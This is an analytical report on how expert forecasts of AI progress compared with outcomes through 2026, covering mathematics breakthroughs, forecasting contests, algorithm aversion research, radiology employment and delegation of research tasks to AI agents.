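| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | not by late 2023 | about 2 years late or more |
| Write a history essay that earns high school grades | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | about 3 years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 | about 25 years early |
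| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | 2059 | 2026 | about 33 years early |
| The same | 2023 | 2045 | 2026 | about 19 years early |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | about 24 years early |

Several of these scores involve a judgement. The poker date is 2019, when the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player games, although it never entered the World Series. The essay date is the release of GPT-4, the OpenAI language model that earned the top grade on an American school history exam in 2023. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, on which the best student scored 90. For research mathematics, the 2016 milestone also required machines to routinely come up with the theorems themselves. The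 evidence for that is weaker, because in the best-known results of 2026 machines answered questions that people had asked.

Whether a forecast came true can depend on how its milestone was worded. Researchers expected that by 2022 a program would win at least half its games against the best players of StarCraft II, a fast strategy game. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active players, but its results did not show that it could beat the very best half the time, so it did not meet the milestone.

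Wording also affects the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, some respondents named the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others estimated the chance for fixed years, and their answers put the 50 percent point 34 years away. Grace and colleagues combined the two and got 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead of every task, they got 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts.

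The forecast date for all tasks also moved suddenly, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It had barely changed before then, since the 2016 survey gave 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from 2019 that also gave 2060. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so researchers seem to have revised their dates after it surprised them.

### Driving and personal assistants

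Some forecasters named tasks that would be hard for computers. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving in traffic as an example of what computers could not do. They found it hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules for turning left across oncoming cars, because the driver takes in so much at once.

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads about five years later. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless ride service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. In February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, describes self-driving cars as already much safer than human drivers. This safety record comes from the places where the companies have chosen to operate, so it doesn't show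 that the cars would do as well on a snowy mountain road.

Levy and Murnane were probably right that nobody could write out the rules for a left turn, but they wrongly assumed that a computer would need written rules to make one. Engineers instead trained the software on large numbers of examples, much as Turing had proposed for his child machine.

In 2014, Brian Tomasik wrote an imagined history of the future that included dates for digital personal assistants. In 2035, people trust them to carry out some mundane tasks on their own, and in 2065 they are as good as a human personal assistant in most cases. Tomasik introduced a companion story about military robots as made up and probably mostly wrong. The story about assistants is equally speculative, so its dates are better read as a guide to what seemed reasonable than as forecasts.

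The 2035 stage arrived about nine years early, since by 2026 companies were selling agents that could send email and buy things for their users. It is harder to tell how close the 2065 stage is, because a good assistant also has to notice what the employer forgot to ask for. Tomasik became more cautious in 2015, writing that powerful software tools would come long before competent autonomous agents, because acting with common sense is much harder than doing one specialised job.

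### Mathematics in 2026

The largest errors on the slow side concern mathematics. AI produced a series of major results there in little more than six months.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | An OpenAI model |
| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI |
| October | 706 results released together | OpenAI |
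| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude |
| 23 November | Proofs of VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| 4 December | Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | An OpenAI model |

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A simple square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, and a carefully scaled grid gives somewhat more. Paul Erdős, who posed the problem in 1946, conjectured that the maximum grows no faster than *n* raised to the power 1 + δ, where δ shrinks towards zero as *n* increases. OpenAI (2026) announced arrangements for which δ stays above a fixed positive number, and a mathematician at Princeton then showed that this number can be 0.014. The proof used ideas from algebraic number theory, which specialists had not expected to be relevant.

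A general-purpose OpenAI model found the proof while the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. A company can make its model look more reliable than it is by trying many problems and announcing a success, so one such result is little evidence of how often the model succeeds. Later results made this less of a concern. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that mathematicians using AI had solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September.

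VP ≠ VNP is a statement about how much calculation a problem requires. For a two-by-two table of numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Both are also defined for larger tables, and mathematicians know fast ways to calculate the determinant. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no similar shortcut exists for the permanent. Anthropic's proof, by an internal Claude model, runs to 70 pages, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own proof on the same day and that both companies supplied versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

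The smooth Poincaré conjecture is that any four-dimensional space with the basic form of a sphere can be turned into the standard sphere smoothly, without creases. OpenAI says its model constructed spaces for which this is impossible. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes six papers totaling about 465 pages and a Lean proof of the central claim, and reports that the work still awaits independent verification.

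Even short-range expert forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress. In an interview for Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve some famous ones within a few years. Both happened in less than a year. He also speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

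Riemann and Navier–Stokes were both among the Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. After OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes, superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting contests, gave only a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. A 10 percent forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens. But the forecasts from the 2016 survey, the 2023 survey, Tao and the superforecasters all underestimated how fast machines would advance in mathematics, and so many errors in the same direction are unlikely to be bad luck.

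OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture autonomously, but the Riemann proof is less clearly the work of a machine alone. Alpöge recalled steering the proof towards a promising approach before Claude got ahead of him near the end.

### Forecasting world events

Forecasting covers elections, wars, prices and anything else people ask about, so it resembles the decisions of governments and firms much more than geometry does. Metaculus, a website where people predict such events, runs a seasonal contest open to people and machines. AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the contest that ended on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI had won before. In the spring contest, people took the top two places and an AI came third.

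Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cautions that luck plays a large part in every such contest, since each has only about fifty questions. In a separate comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems against superforecasters on an evolving set of questions. Hindustan Times reports that the institute's July analysis suggested the two were level, which would mean the AI systems already outperform nearly all people. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would not overtake professional forecasters until mid-2027. The July result came about a year before that date, though it showed AI drawing level rather than overtaking.

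In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster reverses his claim from a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He had thought that forecasting depended heavily on judgement from lived experience, but he now suspects that people use judgement partly because careful analysis would take them too long. A machine can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, an AI system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board.

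### Where machines still trail

Machines lag most clearly in physical tasks. Robots have folded clothes in demonstrations for years, but the milestone requires them to match the quality and speed of an ordinary shop worker. Researchers in the 2023 survey still placed that in the future, and they did not expect a robot to be able to wire a new house until about 2040. AI as Normal Technology lists football among the tasks that are easy for people and still hard for AI in 2026. The essay also points out that choosing a chess move is easier for a robot than picking up the piece.

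Driving is physical too, but it takes little dexterity. The software has to understand a complicated scene and then choose how far to steer, brake or accelerate. An electrician also has to understand a scene, but then has to push a stiff cable through a badly built wall. The success of driverless cars is therefore better evidence about machine vision than about machine dexterity.

Some purely mental tasks also remain difficult for AI. One is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how a party's election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, rather than just whether the party will win. Conditional forecasts are closer to what a government wants to know before it acts. In late 2026, experts still thought AI was worse at them than the top superforecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They were less sure how it compared with an average smart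 person, and a proper test was still being prepared.

Understanding AI raises the speculative possibility that systems able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might struggle to plan a wedding. A proof is either valid or invalid, but a wedding planner has to work out which relatives should not sit together, often without being told.

### Whether past wins predict future ones

The first premise of the trajectory argument is that machines will overtake people in more tasks because they have already overtaken them in many. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised this reasoning from the 1960s onwards, arguing that early success with simple problems did not show that researchers were on a path to human intelligence. He liked to repeat his brother Stuart's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and counts it as progress towards the moon.

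Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of his time. Simon and Newell's programs did not grow into machines that could handle any problem, and Deep Blue's chess search did not help anyone build a translator. Progress in language came from a different method, in which programs learn from enormous amounts of text. Machines kept winning at new tasks partly because researchers found new methods when the old ones stopped improving. Anyone who projects the trend forward is therefore assuming that researchers will find more new methods, which they have done several times, at intervals nobody predicted.

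Another weakness is that the tests include more games than physical tasks. Researchers like games because the rules are complete, the winner is obvious and a program can practise against itself millions of times. Of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, seven require a machine to play a game, while only three require a robot body: folding laundry, building LEGO sets and running a race through a city.

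Laplace's rule of succession shows how much this matters. It estimates the chance of another success by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of attempts plus two. Suppose machines had reached all 29 milestones that need no body and none of the three that do.

| Group of tasks | Successes | Attempts | Estimated chance for the next task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All milestones | 29 | 32 | 30/34, or 88% |
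| No robot body needed | 29 | 29 | 30/31, or 97% |
| Robot body needed | 0 | 3 | 1/5, or 20% |

Given the same record, the next win can look nearly certain or rather unlikely, depending on the task. The rule assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones, which is usually what people disagree about.

The AI effect, in which people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, distorts the count in the other direction. Many people regarded chess as a high point of human thought before 1997, but after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov that year, it became easy to dismiss the game as calculation. If people remove every task that machines master from the list of "real" tests, the list will always consist of things machines cannot do, and progress will seem to be zero.

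The habit is partly justified. Deep Blue won through speed of calculation, without many of the abilities a human champion needs, so its victory was poor evidence that machines would soon have those abilities. But the trajectory argument doesn't depend on whether a winning machine is intelligent. A program that prices insurance better than actuaries do can take over that work, even if everyone agrees it is only doing arithmetic.

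Forecasters can guard against both distortions by naming the test in advance, as Simon and Newell did for chess. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky making a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis. After earlier results, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky argued that this objection no longer worked, because people had been naming Riemann as a warning sign for decades.

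Some tasks can't be tested because nobody agrees on what would count as doing them better. The philosopher Beckers, in *AAAI*, finds it easy to imagine a machine that outperforms people at heavy computation, but much harder to imagine one with far better social skills. People use those skills to get on with other people, and it is unclear what doing that at a superhuman level would involve. Researchers often replace such a task with one they can measure. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected a machine to produce a song good enough for the American Top 40 by about 2027, whereas Simon had asked for the approval of critics. Sales are easy to count, but they don't necessarily show that the music is good.

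### Moravec's paradox and its critics

If machines' past successes don't reliably predict the next one, a rule about which tasks are easy for machines would help forecasters. The best-known candidate is Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for machines often differs from what is hard for people.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, forecast which tasks machines will master first. He started from Moravec's explanation that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, but very little time to improve abstract reasoning. The human genome is far too small to store the strengths of all the brain's connections, so Erdil concluded that evolution must have improved the brain's design and its way of learning. In skills that evolution improved for a long time, people all perform at a similarly high level and the skill looks easy.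 In newer skills, such as mathematics, the best people are far ahead of the average. He therefore proposed that a wide gap between average and top performers is a sign that machines will master a task early. He expected them to master mathematics, research and software before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

The results in mathematics fit that order well but went against the 2023 survey, whose respondents had expected machines to be able to wire a house about five years before they could prove publishable theorems and ten years before they could solve a Millennium-type problem.

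AI as Normal Technology rejects Moravec's paradox as a guide. The essay argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and that it seems true because researchers ignore two large groups: tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Without these, the remaining tasks are bound to be easy for one and hard for the other. The paradox was also a poor guide to computer vision, which seemed a permanent weakness until it improved dramatically around 2012.

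The essay also argues that machines improve faster at tasks where they get immediate and accurate feedback. A chess program gets this feedback on every game, but nobody can provide it on millions of legal arguments. Legal reasoning should therefore improve more slowly, even though it is as recent in evolutionary terms as chess.

This explanation fits the results in mathematics as well as Erdil's does, because a computer can check a proof in Lean but cannot check a plumber's repair. The two accounts differ on work that humans began doing recently in evolutionary terms but that is hard to check, such as arguing a case in court or running a company. Erdil would expect machines to do well at much of this work fairly early, although he thinks scarce data will hold them back in management. AI as Normal Technology implies that they would struggle with it.

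Forecasting lies between mathematics and law, because its questions can be about anything in the world but each one eventually has a definite answer. Developers can also give an AI system only the information available on some past date, have it forecast events whose outcomes they already know, and repeat the exercise after each change to the system. People can't practise this way because they can't forget what has happened since. The success of AI in forecasting therefore weakens the idea that machines do well only in closed settings with fixed rules, but it leaves open whether they need a reliable way to score their answers.

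### One system in many fields

The generality of newer systems is a better reply to Dreyfus than a longer list of wins. Deep Blue could only play chess, and each early win required a new machine, so it gave little evidence about the next task. By 2026, OpenAI had used a general-purpose model on the unit distance problem, and the leading forecasting systems were built on the same kind of language models that write software and answer questions. When one system improves in many fields at once, success in several of them is better evidence about a new one.

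The developers of the best forecasting systems combine models from several companies, buy data that ordinary models cannot access and make the models debate their answers. But Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind these specialised systems. If that is right, most of the specialised systems' ability comes from the general models they use rather than from these additions.

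The reply is much weaker for physical work. Learning from text teaches a model a lot of mathematics, programming and history, but gives it little practice at gripping a wet pipe. Nobody knows yet how well the methods that worked for text will work for physical tasks. Researchers were also wrong about computer vision shortly before it improved, so the long record of slow progress in robotics is not a safe reason to expect progress to stay slow.

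### Direction, order and dates

Forecasters were usually right about what computers would eventually do. A computer became the strongest chess player, and computers now prove important theorems. Levy and Murnane, however, wrongly predicted that driving would stay with people. The correct forecasts are not very impressive, because a forecast that machines will eventually do something can be late but can never be proved wrong.

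The researchers surveyed in 2016 did surprisingly well at predicting the order in which machines would master mental tasks. They expected success at poker first, then school essays, the Putnam contest and research mathematics, and machines reached the four in that order. They were wrong when they compared mental tasks with physical ones, since they expected machines to manage laundry before essays. Respondents to the 2023 survey made a similar mistake when they expected machines to wire houses before proving theorems.

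The forecasts were least accurate about dates. The predicted dates for those four mental tasks were spread over 39 years, from 2020 to 2059, but the actual dates fell between 2019 and 2026. Researchers apparently assumed that tasks much harder for people would also take machines much longer to master. Once a general method worked, machines went from writing essays good enough for school to producing mathematics good enough for top journals in about three years.

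## Whether people hand over tasks that machines do better

The second premise of the trajectory argument is that people hand over the tasks that machines do better. Its usual defence is competition. A firm that uses a better or cheaper machine gains an advantage, its rivals have to do the same or lose business, and managers get used to leaving decisions to software. The evidence supports the premise for some tasks, but people have kept others for decades after a machine could do them better. They also hand over a good deal of work that machines still do worse.

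### How competition would produce handover

Suppose two food wholesalers each sell $100 million of goods a year and make $3 million in profit. One starts using a forecasting program that orders stock better than its human buyers, and spoilage falls by $1 million. That wholesaler can cut its prices by 1 percent and still make $3 million. If the other wholesaler matches those prices without the program, its profit falls to $2 million, and if it doesn't match them, it loses customers. The second wholesaler's owner therefore has a strong reason to buy the program, even if he would rather keep his buyers.

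Edge's short 2015 essay *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* predicts that company boards will delegate more to computers as the machines improve at management. People nominally run companies through these boards, but the boards already delegate routinely. In the essay's words, "corporate boards of the future will be circuit boards". Its example is the trading machines of investment banks, which, by its account, put human day traders out of business. It also predicts that machines will move on from investing and accounting to strategy "until they are running the world", and that most people will be better off, with cheaper goods and more leisure.

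AI Impacts similarly argues that human control of a car may soon become a disadvantage and therefore rare, and that the same could happen wherever people now use their judgement.

Share trading suits this argument unusually well because a bank knows by the end of the day whether its program made money, and it keeps the profit. In other fields, the people who choose between a person and a machine often don't find out which is more accurate, and somebody else may bear the consequences of the mistakes. Psychologists have studied one such case for about a century.

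### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In the clinical method, a professional judges from the facts. In the statistical method, also called mechanical or actuarial, a fixed formula combines the facts, so the same facts always give the same prediction. Many of these formulas are simple enough to work out by hand.

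*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes an early study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, published in 1928 by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. His formula for predicting how prisoners would do on parole counted how many of 21 facts about each prisoner were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the formula at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

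In a 1943 study, college counsellors and a formula each predicted the grades of new students. The counsellors had test scores, school records, questionnaires and an interview with each student, while the formula used only one aptitude score and the student's school grades. The formula was more accurate than the counsellors for men and about as accurate for women.

The widest gap was in a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Psychiatric staff and a 30-item scale each predicted how well 343 patients would respond. The scale was correct for about 81 percent of patients and the psychiatrists for about 45 percent. Many of the scale's items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient, so its advantage came largely from how it combined them.

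Meehl found about 20 such studies. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians, and a later correction changed that one from a win for the clinicians to a tie. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Psychologists, social workers, parole board members and other professionals predicted such things as diagnoses, violence and job success. Grove and colleagues left out studies that let the professionals skip the hardest cases. In most of the remaining studies the professionals had more information than the formula, and they never had less.

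In an earlier summary, Grove and Meehl counted a method as better only if its lead was about as large as the difference between being right 60 percent of the time and 50 percent. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the two roughly tied in the other 64. The eight studies that favored the professionals had no obvious feature in common. How much experience and training the professionals had made little difference.

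A formula usually costs less than an expert's time, so it has an advantage even when the two perform equally well. If competition worked here as it does for the wholesalers, it should have favoured the formula in 128 of the 136 studies.

Grove and Meehl wrote that most professionals still relied on their own judgement after 66 years of consistent findings. Vrieze and Grove wrote to 491 American clinical psychologists for *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009), and 183 replied. Of those, 98 percent made predictions by clinical judgement and 31 percent used mechanical methods. The most common reason they gave for not using a formula was that the whole approach was misguided. *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* also concludes that psychologists rarely use formulas to combine information, although it notes that some of the surveys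 are old.

Some professionals answered that they used both their own judgment and statistical formulas, so they didn't need to choose between them. Grove and Meehl replied that a parole board reviewing a prisoner's file still has to choose a way to combine the facts in it.

Competition was probably weak because bad predictions did the professionals little harm. A client sees one prediction, may learn the outcome only years later, and never sees what the formula would have predicted, so a psychologist can be wrong more often than a formula for a whole career without losing clients over it.

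### What people do after seeing a machine err

The clinicians might have resisted formulas out of professional pride, but experiments show similar behaviour in people with no profession to defend. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people choose between a statistical model and a human forecaster.

In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They read real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details, and predicted how each applicant had later ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the paid part, some people saw how well the model did on 15 applicants, some saw how well they themselves did, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus, a dollar for each close prediction, would depend on the model's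 next ten predictions or their own.

In the studies that used this task, people's average error was 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's. In two other studies, which asked people to rank American states by number of airline passengers, it was 90 to 97 percent larger. The model was the better choice in every group, but people who had seen it make predictions, and therefore mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not.

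This was true even of people who had watched the model beat them, although the effect in that group was too small to be statistically clear in one of the airline studies. A repeat with more than 1,000 people found the same effect. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, but seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in that person in only one of them. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who dismisses their own bad detour but stops trusting a GPS device that makes the same mistake.

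The choice involved little money. In the first study, people would have earned an average of $1.78 by using the model and $1.38 by using their own predictions. A firm that loses millions through bad forecasts has a much stronger reason to use a model despite disliking it.

Other experiments seemed to find the opposite. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, gave them some advice, and let them revise the estimate. They measured how far people moved:

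Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, is told 163 as advice, and changes the guess to 153, the weight given to the advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. It would be 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely.

Everyone in this experiment got the same advice, 163 pounds. Logg and colleagues told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when told it came from the algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from people. The gap was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction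 result, and the researchers on average expected people to trust the algorithm less.

In another experiment, people chose whose estimate would decide their bonus. 88 percent chose an algorithm's over another participant's, and 66 percent chose an algorithm's over their own. Seventy American national security professionals behaved more like Meehl's clinicians. They gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people, who had listened to it.

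The two sets of experiments are compatible. Logg and colleagues tested people who had not yet seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model make mistakes also either preferred it or were about evenly split. People seem to start out fairly trusting and lose that trust when they see errors, which any useful forecaster will eventually make.

MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a review of 163 studies, with about 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 kinds of decision. The review found that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and also think the task doesn't require attention to them as individuals. Fraud detection meets both conditions, but therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis don't. Patients therefore often prefer a human doctor to check for skin cancer even when the AI is more accurate, according to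 MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). The review also found that people reacted more favourably to AI in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour. The American Marketing Association describes another review with a similar result, in which people rated human and AI advice about equally as bystanders but preferred human advice when they had to act on it.

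Aversion to algorithms is also fairly easy to reduce. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. In the 2015 studies, participants had to accept all of the model's predictions or none. Most real software lets users overrule bad answers and keep good ones, so those studies probably exaggerate how often people reject machines at work.

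But competition between firms has not removed the problem. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, although the firms that did made fewer errors. Some of that difference may come from the firms themselves, since steady sales are easier to forecast by any method. Even so, many firms were apparently missing out on more accurate forecasts.

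These experiments are only limited evidence of whether people will hand over tasks, because they let each person choose. A bank customer usually cannot decide whether a person or a program checks a payment for fraud, and a patient has little say in which software a hospital buys. When an organisation makes the choice, its costs and legal duties matter more than its customers' preferences.

### Radiology ten years after Hinton's forecast

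Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, would outperform them within five years. The New Republic quotes him adding that it might take ten years, a period that ended in 2026.

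Demand for radiologists rose. In the figures below, the data on training positions come from Inside Story, and the official projection comes from *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't replace human workers* (Eadicicco, 2026). The other figures come from *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

| Radiology in the United States | Figure |
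|---|---|
| Active radiologists | up about 10% in ten years |
| Case load, 2018 to early 2025 | up 25% |
| Training positions, 2025 | 1,208, a record |
| Average pay, 2025 | $571,000, up 9% in a year |
| Job postings, May 2026 | 7,469 |
| Projected growth in jobs, 2024 to 2034 | 5%, against 3% for all occupations |

A lack of capable software does not fully explain why AI has not replaced radiologists. CheXNet, a free AI model from 2017, detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Eadicicco reports that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration are for radiology. About half of American radiologists use AI in some way.

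Payment rules are part of the explanation. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. A hospital that let software read these scans alone would save the physician's time but lose the fee. It is also unclear who would be liable if the software missed a tumour. The hospital therefore has little to gain from handing the task over completely, even if the software is excellent.

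Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Software that finds pneumonia does only part of the image reading. Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies the medical workforce, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that doctors who spend less time reading scans spend more time on their other tasks. AI has also increased demand for scans by making them faster and cheaper.

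Hinton now admits that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon, but he still thinks he was right about its direction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

Some hospital managers think hospitals could already hand over much more work to machines. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, disagrees and argues that the risk would pass to patients. Neither side is neutral, because Katz's hospitals would save money on radiologists' salaries and the site's readers earn those salaries.

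Software already does some of radiologists' work, sorting scans by urgency and drafting text. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, or one every three to four minutes if the shift lasted ten hours. His company now sells a program that writes the conclusions of radiology reports and, according to Chang, saves nearly an hour per shift. The radiologist still signs the report, so the program's influence depends on how carefully a tired doctor reads the draft, which employment figures can't measure.

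Radiology therefore refutes the forecast that radiologists would soon become obsolete because machines would read images better. It is a weaker test of whether hospitals would let machines read scans if they could choose freely, because the payment rules penalise them for doing so.

### Hurricane forecasts and the final say

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center compare the output of several computer models and then make their own official forecast of where each Atlantic storm will go and how strong it will be. They have used AI models since June 2025.

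One of these comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good, on average, as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, which can give a town an extra day to prepare. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model with the center's forecasts up to 6 September 2026. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, with up to 30 percent less error at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

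Part of one season contains few storms, so the size of the lead is uncertain. But the center ranks the model among its best tools, and it reached that view far sooner than clinical psychologists accepted formulas. Storm forecasts are easy to judge because forecasters know within five days where the storm went and can score every model on every storm. A forecaster who sees the AI miss one storm also has its record on all the others, whereas people in the aversion experiments had seen at most 15 predictions.

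People still issue the official storm forecast, and they may have good reasons to keep the final say. The AI model may have few precedents for an unusual storm, or someone may need to explain a warning to the officials who order evacuations. The official forecast may be less accurate as a result than the AI's alone. The model still has more influence than this arrangement suggests, because forecasters who respect its record will often move the official track towards its prediction. A state governor who reads only the official forecast may be acting largely on the AI's output without knowing it.

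### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah regulators allowed software to prescribe acne medication, a power that doctors normally hold. In the Nolla Health pilot, physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance after 100 patients, and after 500 they review only a sample.

Suppose 5,000 patients use the service and get one prescription each. If physicians check the minimum 10 percent of cases after the first 500, they will review 100 + 400 + 450 = 950 prescriptions, or 19 percent. They will approve only 100, or 2 percent, before the patient receives the prescription. After the 500th patient, the software decides nearly every case on its own.

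Scan-reading software has been tested against specialists for years and still can't replace the physician's final reading for Medicare. Utah, by contrast, let Nolla's AI prescribe treatments that go on the skin and seldom do serious harm, although nobody has shown that it prescribes better than a dermatologist. Nolla sells the service mainly on price. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), notes that Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. A renewal is a more cautious first step because a doctor has already chosen the drug.

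If the early reviews reveal serious errors, Utah can stop the pilot or keep physicians involved for longer. The schedule shows what regulators were willing to permit in October 2026, but they may not keep to it.

### Handing over work that machines often fail

Researchers at AI companies hand over many tasks that machines do less well than the researchers themselves. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI looked at research tasks that its staff had given to AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46 percent of them without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. A human researcher would be expected to complete more than half.

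Delegating to the agents can still save time. Let *T* be the hours a researcher needs to do the task, *k* the hours needed to explain it to the agent and check the result, and *p* the agent's chance of success. If the researcher has to redo every failed task from the beginning, the average time with the agent is:

*k* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

This is less than *T* whenever *p* is greater than *k* ÷ *T*. The agent has to succeed often enough to save more time than the researcher spends on instructions and checking, which it can do even if it is worse than the researcher, or bad at the task.

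The table applies the formula to a task that takes three hours by hand. The checking times are invented, but the success rates come from OpenAI. They include 79 percent for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model.

| Agent's success rate | Average hours if *k* is 30 minutes | Average hours if *k* is 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (all tasks, March) | 2.8 | 3.8 |
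| 46% (all tasks, October) | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Delegation was already slightly worthwhile in March if checking was quick, but if checking was slow, it still wasted time in October, except for tasks such as monitoring. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users, so a researcher would gain from delegating those only if explaining and checking took less than a quarter of the time the researcher would need to do the work.

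The formula leaves out the price of the agent and any errors the researcher fails to notice, which can do harm that far outweighs the time saved. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI runs its own models and so pays less than that, but these agents are clearly more than a cheap substitute for staff. They can work on many tasks at once while the researcher does something else, which may be worth paying for even if they often fail.

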